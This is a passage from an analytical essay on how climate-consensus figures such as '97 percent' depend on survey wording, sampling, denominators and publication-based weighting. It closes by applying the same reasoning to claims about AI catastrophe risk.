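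| 2013 | Email to a longer list | 286 | 6% | 52% | 10% |
| 2015–16 | Email to updated lists | 651 | 17% | 23% | 14% |

Bray and von Storch call their later samples "convenience" samples, meaning that they used the names they could easily get. To defend their low response rates, they cited a study of election polls in which postal surveys with response rates near 20 percent were more accurate than those with higher rates, though they conceded that this might not hold for every survey. They also wrote that scientists who chose not to take part should not criticise the results, which may be fair to Bray and von Storch but does not reduce non-response bias.

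### Where the largest jump falls

Most questions used a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point. In 1996 and 2003, 1 meant strong agreement on the two main questions, while from 2008 onwards 7 meant "very much" convinced. The table shows the earlier averages subtracted from 8, so that a higher number always means more agreement.

| Claim | 1996 | 2003 | 2008 | 2013 | 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
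| Warming, or climate change, is under way | 4.61 | 5.59 | 6.44 | 6.56 | 6.65 |
| Climate change is mostly human-caused | 3.83 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.74 | 5.97 |

In 1996 about 41 percent of those who answered the second question agreed to some degree, and slightly more disagreed. The share agreeing rose to 56 percent in 2003, 81 percent in 2013 and 87 percent in 2015–16.

The average on human causes rose by 2.14 points over the two decades, and 1.30 of those points came between 2003 and 2008, when the question also changed. The earlier rounds asked whether respondents agreed that "climate change is mostly the result of anthropogenic causes". The later ones asked how convinced they were that most "recent or near future" climate change is, or will be, the result of such causes. The new wording is easier to accept because it brings in future change and excludes the distant past, such as the ice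 ages, which the old wording could cover.

Bray and von Storch warned in their 2013 report that wording and labels had sometimes differed between rounds. In a 2010 RealClimate post, *What do climate scientists think?*, Gavin and Eric complained of "mis-specified or ambiguous survey questions" and linked to a discussion of the 2008 questionnaire as an example.

### Models and impacts

Questions about climate models changed much less, so they serve as a rough control. In each round, respondents rated how well atmospheric models deal with particular processes, from 1 (very inadequate) to 7 (very adequate). They also rated whether scientists knew enough to assess the effects of greenhouse gases.

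| Item | 1996 | 2003 | 2008 | 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models: clouds | 3.06 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.40 |
| Models: precipitation | 3.16 | 3.29 | 2.92 | 3.78 |
| Models: movement of air | 4.60 | 4.45 | 4.30 | 4.79 |
| Models: radiation | 4.63 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 5.43 |
| Knowledge of greenhouse gas effects | 4.47 | 4.84 | 4.66 | 5.53 |

All these ratings fell between 2003 and 2008, while agreement on human causes jumped. Respondents could have become more certain of the cause without gaining confidence in the models. But the fall in the greenhouse gas rating is evidence against reading the whole jump as a change of opinion, since that question is about the same cause.

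Bray and von Storch also mistakenly report no statistically significant improvement in the greenhouse gas figures between 1996 and 2003, because their summary table gives a significance value of 0.093. The detailed results show that 0.093 is the standard error and that the improvement was highly significant.

In the abstract of a paper on all five rounds, posted on the blog Klimazwiebel (2017), the two researchers conclude that ratings of the models changed little in 20 years. They suggest that scientists became convinced mainly by the IPCC's repeated assessments, which drew on past climates and on statistical analysis of measured temperatures. "Changed little" fits the rating for clouds, but not the rating for radiation, which rose 0.8 points. The surveys did not ask respondents what had persuaded them, so the suggestion about the IPCC is a guess.

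Agreement was also weaker on impacts. In 2008, respondents averaged 5.57 when asked how convinced they were that climate change was a very serious and dangerous threat to humanity, but 3.56 when asked how certainly scientists could attribute recent disasters to it. They rated the potential for catastrophe within 50 years, if nobody adapted or cut emissions, at 4.61 for their own country and 5.70 for other parts of the world. In the 2013 report, 81 percent were on the convinced side of the scale about climate change being a serious threat and 14 percent were on the other side, though the report describes this as "almost unanimous agreement".

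Bray, analysing the series in 2010, found two groups who disagreed with the IPCC. One believed that the panel overestimated climate change, while a newer group, including many IPCC participants, believed that it underestimated some effects. A consensus figure that treats all disagreement with the IPCC as scepticism would count both groups as sceptics.

S. Robert Lichter's 2007 survey, which the polling firm Harris Interactive conducted for a research group at George Mason University, found a similar division. The group headlined its results "Climate Scientists Agree on Warming, Disagree on Dangers".

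### The password in the announcement

In 2003 Bray and von Storch announced their online survey in the Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society, on a climate mailing list and on institutional lists in Germany and Denmark. The announcement included the questionnaire's password, so anyone who received a forwarded copy could take part.

Critics, including the blogger Tim Lambert, objected that sceptics could submit the form several times. They also claimed that someone had posted the survey to a sceptics' mailing list. Bray and von Storch repeated this claim in their 2007 report without confirming or denying it. Even if the claim was false, the sampling frame was flawed because nobody knows how many people saw the notices. The response rate therefore can't be calculated, and nobody can define the group that the 558 respondents represent.

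The two researchers replied that people alarmed about the climate could have abused the survey in the same way. They also compared the answers with those from 1996. One statistical test found no discernible difference on 34 of the 67 questions that the two rounds shared, and a second test gave a result for only one question. This comparison is a weak defence because the first test evidently found differences on the other 33 questions, when chance alone would produce three or four. The test also cannot distinguish a change of opinion from an influx of sceptics, and the two effects could have cancelled out if they pushed the results in opposite directions.

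The answers put some limit on how far intruders could have lowered the 2003 average. About 10 percent of respondents strongly disagreed in 2003 that climate change was mostly human-caused, the same as in 1996, although milder disagreement had fallen from 34 to 19 percent. Intruders could have produced this pattern, but so could a core of scientists who had not changed their minds. Removing everyone who strongly disagreed would raise the 2003 average from 4.38 to about 4.8, and also removing those one step milder would raise it to about 5.2, still half a point below the 2008 average. Intruders alone are therefore unlikely to account for the rise between 2003 and 2008.

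From 2008 onwards, each invitation allowed only one completed form, and a second submission overwrote the first.

### The 2012 survey and "don't know"

*Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming* (Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues, 2014) reported a survey of 1,868 scientists who worked on the physical climate, impacts or mitigation. The team included John Cook, who had led the 2013 abstract count. The researchers had contacted about 6,550 people in the spring of 2012, deliberately including known critics, according to *Climate Science Survey. Questions and Responses* (2015), the full account of the answers by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. The response rate was therefore about 29 percent.

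Scientists and public commentators with a wide range of opinions reviewed the questions beforehand. Some respondents still thought the survey favoured the alarmist side, but more thought it favoured the sceptics, according to Skeptical Science's *Survey confirms scientific consensus on human-caused global warming*.

Agreement rose with expertise. Among the roughly half of respondents who had published more than ten peer-reviewed climate papers, 90 percent explicitly agreed that greenhouse gases were the dominant driver of recent warming.

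As with papers, the percentage depends on the denominator. If 700 of 1,000 scientists say that greenhouse gases caused more than half of the warming, 100 say half or less and 200 say they don't know, agreement is 70 percent of everyone but 87.5 percent of those who gave an estimate. A "don't know" may come from an economist who has never studied the question (N in the earlier notation) or from a physicist who thinks the evidence is still insufficient (U), and the results don't show which.

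Including "don't know" answers in the denominator also affects comparisons between groups. Specialists are less likely to give such answers, so the percentage who agree can rise with expertise even when the ratio of supporters to opponents stays the same.

Critics reached much lower figures from the same survey. The best-known example is Fabius Maximus' *The 97% consensus of climate scientists is only 47%* (2015). If 90 percent of the well-published half agreed, they alone made up 45 percent of all respondents, so a total of 47 percent would mean that hardly anyone in the other half agreed. The blog must therefore have used a narrower test of agreement than Verheggen and colleagues did.

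### How much opinion changed

In the Bray and von Storch series, the average answer on human causes rose by 2.14 points between 1996 and 2015–16. It rose by 0.55 from 1996 to 2003, when the wording stayed the same but the sample went from largely European to two-thirds American and may have included uninvited respondents. It rose by another 1.30 from 2003 to 2008, when the wording, the scale and the sample all changed. From 2008 to 2015–16 the question was the same, the lists were similar and the response rates were almost equal. The average rose by 0.29, about three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the American share of respondents also fell from 39 to 23 percent.

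A change in who answered is unlikely to explain the whole rise. If 90 percent of specialists and 35 percent of the others had agreed in both surveys that humans were mostly responsible, specialists would have had to grow from 11 to 95 percent of the sample for overall agreement to rise from 41 to 87 percent. But the share of respondents working mainly on modelling, observations or physical processes was 52 percent in 1996 and 56 percent in the nearest equivalent categories in 2015–16.

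That comparison rules out only a shift between fields. In every field, scientists who doubted the human role may have become less willing to reply over the years.

Opinion appears to have been fairly stable by the end of the survey series. When asked how much of the warming since 1850 was due to humans, 82 percent of respondents in 2013 said more than half. In 2015–16, 84 percent did, a difference well within the range of chance.

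## Weighting scientists by publications and citations

In a 2010 RealClimate post, Gavin and Eric called survey response rates "pitiful" and noted that researchers often fall back on indirect evidence of what scientists think. They were discussing *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, a new paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) by William Anderegg, James Prall, Jacob Harold and Stephen Schneider. Anderegg's team took names from an IPCC report and from public statements, then looked up how much each person had published instead of sending out a questionnaire.

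Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, thought the public should pay most attention to an elite of climate researchers. According to *Politics of climate expertise. Part II* (2011), a critical post on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, he identified this elite by their publications and citations and included ecologists and economists as well as physical scientists.

The paper has two main results, and some objections apply to only one of them. Among the most-published researchers on the list, 97 to 98 percent accepted that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the warming since about 1950. The researchers who did not accept this had weaker publication records.

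### From 1,372 names to the top 200

Of the 903 people in the "convinced" group, 619 had contributed to the physical science volume of the IPCC's 2007 report, and the rest had signed at least one of four public statements supporting the consensus. The "unconvinced" group had 472 members, who had each signed at least one of a dozen statements, dated 1992 to 2009, that disputed the IPCC's conclusions. Three people were in both groups, so the list had 1,372 names.

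The team searched Google Scholar for each name together with the word "climate" and counted the results. They excluded anyone with fewer than 20 climate publications, which removed about 80 percent of the unconvinced and less than 10 percent of the convinced, leaving 908 researchers. They then ranked the researchers by number of climate publications. The first two percentages in the table are calculated from the group sizes, and the other three are the published results.

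| Part of the list | Unconvinced | Share convinced |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,372 | 472 | about 66% |
| At least 20 climate publications (908) | 93 | about 90% |
| 200 most-published | 5 | 97.5% |
| 100 most-published | 3 | 97% |
| 50 most-published | 1 | 98% |

The 97 to 98 percent figure therefore describes at most 200 people. The 20-publication minimum does not affect this figure, because everyone in the top 200 had published far more than 20 papers. But it removed most of the unconvinced researchers before the team calculated averages, which affects the comparison of the two groups' records. Among those who remained, the four most-cited papers of each convinced researcher averaged 172 citations, compared with 105 for the unconvinced.

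### A share of this list

In a random sample, every member of a population has a known chance of selection. Here, selection depended on whether a person had written for the IPCC or signed a public statement, which greatly affects the raw share convinced. Of the 619 IPCC contributors, 117 had also signed one of the supporting statements, so a list of signers alone would have about 401 convinced and 472 unconvinced people. The share convinced would be 46 percent, which is not a credible estimate of the share among climate scientists.

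In an August 2010 commentary for RealClimate, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues wrote that excluding the IPCC contributors who had signed no public statement gave similar results, though the commentary included no figures. If so, their results depend mostly on how they ranked the scientists.

Ranking doesn't make the list representative, however. Let c be the chance that a prolific convinced researcher got onto the list, and d the chance for a prolific unconvinced one. Then:

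Odds of being convinced, on the list = true odds × (c / d)

A share of 97.5 percent means odds of 39 to 1. If convinced researchers were twice as likely as unconvinced ones to be listed, the true odds were 19.5 to 1, or 95 percent. If they were five times as likely, the true share was 89 percent. If instead the unconvinced were twice as likely to be listed, the true share was almost 99 percent. The direction of the bias is unclear, because the IPCC report brought in hundreds of active researchers who never had to sign anything, but the organisers of dissenting statements had 18 years to collect names.

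Many researchers were on neither side of the list. Anderegg and colleagues acknowledged that some employers forbid staff to sign public statements and that some scientists refuse on principle, and wrote that "the undeclared are not necessarily undecided". They pointed to the 97 percent in Doran and Zimmerman's survey, whose respondents they wrongly described as members of the American Geophysical Union. Nonresponse is a problem for that survey too. But scientists who ignore a questionnaire don't necessarily avoid petitions, so the agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring.

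### Signatures and two camps

A signature may not reveal the opinion the team wanted to measure. Gavin and Eric argued that signing a policy statement shows a policy preference, not acceptance of every scientific point in it. Someone might accept that humans caused most of the warming and still sign a letter against emission limits.

There were also plain mistakes. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Gordon Swaters had withdrawn his support as soon as he found his name on a letter to Canada's prime minister. It also reported that the oceanographer Carl Wunsch was counted as unconvinced because a documentary had quoted him selectively. If so, at least one entry was not based on a signature. Another researcher complained that Anderegg and colleagues had classified him by a statement he signed in 1992. They replied that without him, the top 50 would include no unconvinced researchers.

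Errors of this kind lower the measured consensus. Errors in the convinced group would raise it, and there could be more of them, because the team assumed that about 500 of the IPCC contributors, who had signed nothing, accepted the report's main conclusion. If 5 percent of the 195 researchers counted as convinced in the top 200 were unconvinced, the convinced share would fall from 97.5 to about 93 percent.

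The team argued that anyone who disagreed with the most basic findings would probably have stepped down. This argument is more convincing for a chapter's lead authors than for contributors who supplied a few paragraphs or a data set. Better evidence is that 117 of the 619 had signed a supporting statement and only one had signed an opposing statement.

Another complaint was that two groups can't represent the range of expert opinion. The team replied that the groups were distinct, since only three of the 1,372 people were in both, two of them by mistake. But this shows only that people seldom sign contradictory statements. A scientist who thought humans had caused about half of the warming would have had little reason to sign either kind of statement, and would not have been on the list unless they had worked on the IPCC report. The 97 percent is therefore a share of people who had taken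 a side or whom the team had assigned to one.

O'Neill and Boykoff (2010), in *Climate denier, skeptic, or contrarian?*, a letter to PNAS, objected to the paper's use of "climate denier" as a key term and thought that the two-group classification would polarise the debate. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, pointed out that they had used "convinced" and "unconvinced" throughout their methods and results. They agreed that finer distinctions among the unconvinced would be ideal, but said that separating sceptics from contrarians would require judging people's motives and funding. Their defence is reasonable, and the choice of label does not alter either result.

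The charge that the study was a blacklist also fails, because the paper contained no names. Its authors refused to give any to journalists, although they posted links to the public statements they had used. Prall also ran a website that listed people, which the team said was separate from the paper's data. Eric thought that some of Prall's classifications there went too far, and he and Gavin warned that classifying scientists by anything beyond their own declarations risks "guilt by association". If scientists become afraid to sign public statements, later studies that use signatures will be less accurate.

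### Comparing the two groups' records

Some of the difference between the two groups' average publication records comes from how the team found the names, a problem that does not affect the 97 percent figure. The IPCC chooses lead authors partly for their research, so most of the convinced group came from a list that already favoured well-published scientists, whereas anyone willing to sign could join the unconvinced group.

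*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (2019) compared 386 prominent contrarians with 386 climate scientists. Only 224 of the contrarians had any paper in its climate data set. Those 224 had written 3,367 papers, while the 224 most-cited scientists had written 12,665. But according to the study's *Addendum*, the researchers had picked the scientists for having the most citations in climate research. A group selected that way would outperform almost any other, including a random group of scientists who accept the consensus. The other 162 contrarians had no paper in the data set, which is more informative because it doesn't depend on whom the researchers chose for comparison.

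Career age could also have distorted the comparison, because people who have worked longer have had more time to publish and be cited. The unconvinced had finished their doctorates about ten years earlier on average, so adjusting for career age would widen the gap. However, many of them had spent their most productive years when climate research was a much smaller field, so they would have had fewer papers containing the word "climate".

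In *Regarding Anderegg et al. and climate change credibility*, Bodenstein (2010) objected that a large majority will do better on such measures because its members cite one another. In *Reply to Bodenstein*, Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010) responded with data on the relative size of the two communities.

A small group's papers need not receive fewer citations on average than a large group's. If each side cited only itself and every paper had the same number of references, the averages would be equal. A gap can appear when citation is one-sided. Suppose that dissenters gave 39 percent of their references to the majority and got none in return. Their papers would then receive about 61 percent as many citations as the majority's, the same ratio as 105 to 172, even if they were just as good. The real figures cover only each person's four most-cited papers, so this example shows how a gap could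 arise but does not explain the actual one. The citation gap does not affect the 97 to 98 percent figure, because the team ranked people by number of publications.

### Circular weighting

Gatekeeping, where journals reject work because of its conclusions, could affect both results. If it lowers dissenters' publication counts, it also pushes them out of the top 200.

In a hypothetical field of 10,000 equally able scientists, 80 percent accept a claim and 20 percent doubt it. Those who accept it publish 20 papers on average, while doubters publish 10 because journals reject half of their work. The number of papers per scientist follows an exponential distribution, so most people publish little and a few publish a great deal.

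| Minimum number of papers | Accept | Doubt | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| 20 | 2,943 | 271 | 92% |
| 40 | 1,083 | 37 | 97% |
| 60 | 398 | 5 | 99% |

In this example, agreement rises steadily with publication record, as it did on the 2010 list, even though the prolific scientists know no more than the others. The same pattern would appear if journals were fair and doubters did weaker research. Whenever accepting a claim helps people publish, a publication count partly reflects the agreement it is supposed to support. Ranking AI researchers by citations could be circular in the same way.

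Narrowing the definition of an expert doesn't solve this. Some critics said Anderegg and colleagues should have counted only researchers who study the detection and attribution of human-caused warming. The team replied that this would shrink the convinced group substantially and leave almost nobody in the unconvinced group. The convinced share would then be close to 100 percent, but doubters may have stayed out of the specialty, as may have happened with Zimmerman's climate specialists.

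The team called the charge of suppression "totally unsupported" and noted that Google Scholar covers journals open to dissenting papers. One such journal, Energy & Environment, published Schulte's recount of abstracts. Dissenters could therefore probably publish somewhere, but a scientist also needs grants, students and a job to produce papers. In another PNAS letter, Aarstad suggested that the dominant view might later prove wrong. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to Aarstad*, answered that claims of group-think in climate science lacked data, and that managing risk was more relevant than waiting to see who was right. Their critics did lack data, but publication counts may still depend on scientists' opinions.

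There is evidence that scientists face pressure, but little of it concerns the cause of warming. Ridgway (2025), in *The scourge of prosocial censorship*, quotes a survey of US faculty in all fields, in which 4 to 11 percent had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Social Feedback Loops That Constrain Climate Science*, an essay by a climate scientist, argues that social pressures shape which climate research gets produced. Such pressures could distort the literature on the impacts of warming without changing what scientists conclude about its cause.

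### Telling expertise from conformity

Anderegg compared qualifications earned before the dispute could affect people's careers, using a sample of the unconvinced and respondents to a survey of US climate scientists. He found that 30 percent of the unconvinced had no documented doctorate or one outside the natural sciences, against an estimated 5 percent of the survey's respondents. Nearly half of the remaining unconvinced worked mainly in geology. Climate journals can't have caused these differences, so they are good evidence that many signers had never been climate specialists. They are weaker evidence about the 93 who passed the 20-publication minimum, and it is for this group that gatekeeping is a serious question.

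For those 93, researchers could use the dates of the statements to compare output before and after signing. If journals punish known dissenters, a scientist's output should fall after signing, relative to that of colleagues with similar earlier records. If the scientist was already publishing less than colleagues before signing, the signature can't be the reason for that gap.

Researchers could also test journals directly by sending reviewers two versions of a manuscript, with the same methods but opposite conclusions, and checking whether the ratings differ.

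*Democracy, public policy, and lay assessments of scientific testimony*, an essay on how non-specialists can judge experts, distinguishes whether people are in a position to know something from whether they honestly report what they believe. Publication counts are evidence only about whether they are in a position to know. To test honesty, researchers could compare scientists' anonymous answers with their public statements, or compare scientists who have secure jobs with those who do not. More dissent among those with secure jobs would suggest that others were keeping quiet. Age would complicate this second comparison, because older scientists have more secure jobs but may also have trained before much of the evidence existed. The ten-year difference in the 2010 list fits either explanation.

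Judging scientists by their predictions avoids the problem of peer approval, because measured temperatures don't depend on anyone's reputation. Scientists from both groups could record numerical forecasts for researchers to score later. The forecasts would have to cover decades for the human effect on global temperature to stand out from natural variation.

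## How the wording of the claim changes the measured agreement

Zimmerman's 97 percent figure measures agreement that humans contribute significantly to warming, while Anderegg's measures agreement that humans have caused most of it. People often quote the figure as agreement with a stronger claim than either, such as that climate change is dangerous.

### Five climate claims

People usually apply the figure to one of five claims. From roughly weakest to strongest, they are that the planet has warmed, that humans have contributed, that humans have caused most of the warming, that the effects will be dangerous, and that governments should adopt a given policy.

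Agreement barely falls when the claim changes from "temperatures have risen" to "humans are changing the climate". *Polling scientists on climate change*, by NCSE, an American group that defends science teaching, describes a 2015 paper by Carlton and colleagues, who surveyed nearly 700 biophysical scientists. Of these, 93.6 percent said that temperatures had risen since before 1800, and about 92 percent accepted that humans were changing the climate.

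Researchers have measured agreement about danger less often. In the last Bray and von Storch survey, about 86 percent of respondents were on the convinced side of the scale when asked whether climate change was a serious and dangerous threat to humanity, according to DeSmog's *Survey Shows Strength of Climate Science* (2016). *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 88 percent of IPCC authors called climate change a crisis. Lichter's 2007 survey found less alarm. According to a reader's comment on Skeptical Science, 84 percent of its 489 respondents said that human-induced warming was occurring, but only 41 percent rated its likely effects at 8 or more on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 10 (catastrophic).

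| Claim | Agreement | Who or what agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The planet has warmed | 90% | Earth scientists, 2008 |
| | 93.6% | Biophysical scientists in Carlton's survey |
| Humans have contributed | 97.4% | 77 climate specialists, 2008 |
| | 97.1% | Abstracts taking a position, 1991–2011 |
| | 93% | 124 climate specialists in the American Meteorological Society |
| Humans have caused most of it | 78% | The same 124 specialists |
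| | 97.5% | The 200 most-published names on Anderegg's list |
| | 98.7% | 153 climate experts, 2019 |
| The effects are or will be dangerous | 86% | Climate scientists, 2015–16 |
| | 88% | IPCC authors, on the word "crisis" |
| A given policy is needed | None | None of the 97 percent studies produced such a figure |

### The implication rule

If one claim implies another, anyone who accepts the stronger and is consistent must also accept the weaker. For a strong claim S that implies a weak claim W:

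Share accepting S ≤ share accepting W

Within a single group, a stronger claim should get no more agreement than a weaker one. Among the 124 specialists from the American Meteorological Society, 93 percent agreed with the weaker claim and 78 percent with the stronger. The rule does not apply between different groups, which is why Anderegg's researchers could agree more with "most" than Zimmerman's respondents as a whole did with "significant".

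A stronger claim can also appear to have more agreement than a weaker one when each percentage has its own denominator. Suppose that 400 papers state that humans contribute to warming and 40 deny it, so that 91 percent of the papers that take a position agree. If only 100 of these papers mention how much of the warming humans caused, and 95 of those put it above half, the stronger claim gets 95 percent. The two results are consistent because the second percentage leaves out most of the papers counted in the first.

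Only the first three climate claims form a chain. Someone could think that warming is mostly natural but dangerous, or mostly human-caused but harmless. Support for a policy is further removed because it also depends on costs and values. A scientist who expects severe damage might oppose a carbon tax as ineffective, while another who expects little damage might support it for cleaner air.

Weakening a claim is an easy way to raise the measured consensus. Christopher Monckton, a British viscount who campaigns against climate policy, demonstrated this at a 2014 conference of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that opposes such policies. By his account in *The climate consensus is not 97%* (Monckton, 2014), he asked 600 delegates six questions, including whether humans were likely to have contributed to warming. He asked anyone who would answer no to raise a hand. Nobody did, and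 he announced a consensus of 100 percent.

Other sceptics have placed themselves in the 97 percent for the same reason, including the climatologist Roy Spencer in testimony to Congress. Skeptical Science replied that Cook's volunteers had found five of Spencer's papers and rated four abstracts as taking no position and one as implicitly minimizing the human role. Those ratings don't show whether he would have said yes to Zimmerman's question.

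The difference between "some" and "most" has practical consequences. Hobbs (2015), in a guest post on Judith Curry's blog, illustrated this with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. One study estimated it at 2.0°C, assuming that greenhouse gases had caused all of the recent warming. Hobbs reasoned that if they had caused half, the estimate would fall to 1.0°C and the case for rapid emission cuts would be much weaker. A scientist who accepts only that humans contribute to warming could accept either estimate.

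### Quoting the figure for a stronger claim

The day after Cook's paper appeared, a tweet from Barack Obama's account said that 97 percent of scientists agreed that climate change was "real, man-made and dangerous". The paper's abstract contains nothing about danger. Daniel Kammen, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, wrote in National Geographic's *Story of A Tweet* (2013) that the campaign group formed to support Obama's agenda had sent the tweet. He printed it beside the abstract and praised the attention it had brought, but did not mention the difference. A Fox News opinion article, *Climate change Mr Obama 97 percent of experts is a bogus number*, pointed out the difference and added that the study had counted publications, not scientists.

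John Kerry, then US secretary of state, did something similar in Jakarta in February 2014. In extracts quoted in the blog post *Secretary of State Kerry climate change* (2014), he starts with the 97 percent who say that climate change is happening and that humans are responsible. He then claims that "they agree on the potential effects" and that the world would "change dramatically for the worse". The surveys of danger suggest that the share of climate scientists who would accept something like this is nearer 85 percent than 97.

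Others have extended the claim of consensus to policy. In December 2014 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Secretary Kerry speaks climate talks* (2014) cited 97 percent agreement on "a real and immediate problem" that all countries must act on. Obama was more careful in a June 2013 speech at Georgetown University, which Friends of Science's *97% Consensus?* (2014) quotes. He said the 97 percent acknowledged that the planet is warming and that human activity contributes, which is about what the studies had measured. But he used the figure to support the statement that "the question is not whether we need to act", which a count of papers on the cause of warming cannot settle.

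Smaller changes in wording are easier to miss. In Richard Harris's report for the American network NPR, *Scientists Agree On Climate Change, Why Doesn't The Public?* (2013), the presenter introduced the study as a finding about scientists who say that humans have "largely" caused climate change. Većkalov and colleagues reported 97 to 99.9 percent agreement in the peer-reviewed literature that the climate is changing as a result of human activity. The University of Amsterdam's press release for their study, *Scientific consensus can strengthen pro climate attitudes in society* (2024), gave the same range as a share of climate scientists and called human activity the "primary cause".

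Cook and colleagues are partly to blame for the confusion over which claim their figure supports. In their introduction, they say they set out to measure the consensus that human activity is "very likely causing most" of the current warming. In their abstract, they report 97.1 percent agreement that humans "are causing" it, and their total supports only this weaker wording.

### The 0.3 percent recount

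The climatologist David Legates and three co-authors, including Monckton and Willie Soon, tested Cook's abstracts against the wording of that introduction. *Climate Consensus and 'Misinformation'* (Legates et al. 2015), which appeared online in 2013, reported that just 0.3 percent of the abstracts endorsed the claim that humans had caused most of the warming since 1950.

Monckton's *0.3% consensus, not 97.1%*, an earlier version of the argument, explains the calculation. Monckton read the 64 abstracts rated level 1, the rating for abstracts that state humans are the main cause of global warming, and concluded that 23 did not say this. The remaining 41 are 0.34 percent of all 11,944 abstracts.

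The recount is right that very few abstracts state the strong claim, and Cook's volunteers probably put too many at level 1. Hobbs looked at the five level 1 abstracts from 1991 to 1995 and accepted only one, by Richard Tol. Another related the rise in greenhouse gases to human activity without attributing any past warming to it. Hobbs was too strict in rejecting a third, which calls greenhouse gases "the dominant contributor to the observed temperature changes", but the volunteers still seem to have misjudged three of the five.

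Authors' ratings of their own papers support the same criticism. In a comment on Cook (2013), *The Consensus Project self-rating data now available*, a reader tabulated the volunteers' and authors' ratings for 2,136 papers. The volunteers put 18 of the abstracts at level 1. The authors put only eight of those 18 papers there, and one author chose the strongest level of rejection.

The division is wrong because Legates and colleagues treated about 11,900 abstracts that did not state the strong claim as if their authors did not accept it. By the same method, the opposite claim, that humans caused less than half of the warming, has the support of nine abstracts, or 0.08 percent, which would imply that almost everyone rejects both claims.

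The reader's table shows how much the abstracts leave out. Authors rated 226 of their 2,136 papers (10.6 percent) at level 1. Volunteers had put only eight of those 226 abstracts at that level and rated 75 as taking no position. Some authors may have rated their own opinion instead of their paper, and those who replied were not a random sample. But even if half of the 226 ratings were wrong, the share would still be about 15 times the 0.3 percent.

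Another of Hobbs's observations counts against the recount, although he meant it as a criticism of Cook. Among abstracts taking a position, the share at level 1 was 1.2 percent in 1991–95 and 1.7 percent in 2008–11. In 1990 the IPCC considered the warming to be the same size as natural variability, and by 2013 it judged it "extremely likely" that humans had caused more than half. If the share hardly changed while the IPCC's position changed so much, counting the abstracts that state the strong claim is a poor way to estimate how many scientists believe it.

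In *The 0.3% “Consensus”*, his announcement of the published paper, Monckton conceded that more than 0.3 percent of climate scientists might hold the view, but insisted that it was unscientific to assume that most scientists believe what they have "neither said nor written". This is a reasonable warning against counting silence as agreement, but it does not justify counting silence as disagreement. Monckton himself counted silence as agreement at the Heartland conference a year later. Despite his concession, The Washington Times (2016) reported that the consensus "was actually closer to 0.3 percent".

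Friends of Science, a Canadian group that disputes the climate consensus, divided the 75 specialists who agreed in Zimmerman's survey by all 3,146 respondents and reported 2.38 percent agreement. Most of the other respondents had also answered yes, so this calculation counts people who agreed as if they had not.

### The share among abstracts that give an amount

A better test of the strong claim uses only abstracts that say how much of the warming humans caused. The main published counts are 64 at level 1 and nine at level 7, which is for attributing less than half to humans:

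Strict share = 64 / (64 + 9) = 87.7%

Hobbs and Skeptical Science both give counts of 65 and 10, which works out to 87 percent. Hobbs took his counts from the project's online database, which holds slightly more abstracts than the paper analysed. The table shows how much the percentage depends on what is counted in the numerator and denominator.

| Counted as agreeing | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
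| 41 abstracts that Monckton accepted | All 11,944 abstracts | 0.3% |
| The same 41 | 4,014 abstracts taking a position or uncertain | 1.0% |
| 64 at level 1 | Level 1 and all 78 rejections | 45% |
| 41 that Monckton accepted | Those 41 and level 7 | 82% |
| 64 at level 1 | Levels 1 and 7 | 88% |
| 228 papers rated level 1 by their authors | 237 rated level 1 or 7 by their authors | 96% |

The 45 percent figure counts all 78 rejections but leaves out the 3,832 abstracts that endorse human-caused warming without giving an amount. The rejections all bear on the strong claim, because an abstract that denies any real human role also denies that humans caused most of the warming. But the calculation excludes the endorsements that give no amount, because accepting the weak claim leaves the strong one open.

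The 82 percent figure is also one-sided, because it applies Monckton's stricter reading to the endorsements but not to the nine rejections. With so few rejections, reclassifying a single abstract changes the strict share by about a percentage point. The authors' 96 percent is the best of these figures because it is based on more papers and on full texts, though it covers only the authors who replied.

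The abstracts alone give only a very wide range for agreement with the strong claim, that humans caused most of the recent warming. Of the 4,014 abstracts in Cook's denominator, at least 64 endorse that claim and at most 3,896 come from authors who accept it, so the share could be anywhere from 1.6 to 97.1 percent. Surveys that ask about "most" directly are much better evidence.

### Five claims about AI

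Public argument about AI similarly mixes claims of different strength. The table lists five of them. "Disempowerment" here means that humans permanently lose control over the future.

| Claim | Kind | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| AI may do serious harm | Factual | None of the others |
| There is at least a 5 percent chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Factual (a forecast) | AI may do serious harm |
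| Reducing that chance should be a global priority | Policy | AI may do serious harm, since there must be some chance to reduce |
| Catastrophe is more likely than not on the present course | Factual (a conditional forecast) | AI may do serious harm; the 5 percent claim follows only with a further assumption |
| AI development should be slowed or stopped | Policy | None of the others |

The further assumption concerns how likely the world is to stay on its present course:

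Chance of catastrophe ≥ chance on the present course × chance of staying on it

If the chance of catastrophe on the present course is above 50 percent and the chance of staying on that course is at least 10 percent, the overall chance of catastrophe is above 5 percent. Most people would accept that the chance of staying on course is at least 10 percent, but not everyone has to. A researcher might put catastrophe at 60 percent on the present course, be 95 percent sure that governments will change course in time, and see no danger if they do. Their overall estimate would be 3 percent.

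Agreement with either policy claim could be higher or lower than agreement with any of the forecasts, because people's policy views don't depend only on how likely they think catastrophe is. A researcher who sees a 1 percent chance of extinction may well want preventing it to be a global priority, while one who sees a 10 percent chance may think nothing useful can be done. Someone who expects catastrophe might still oppose a slowdown for fear that less careful developers would take the lead, and someone who gives extinction no chance might want a slowdown to protect jobs. Support for a slowdown therefore can't be quoted as belief in catastrophe.

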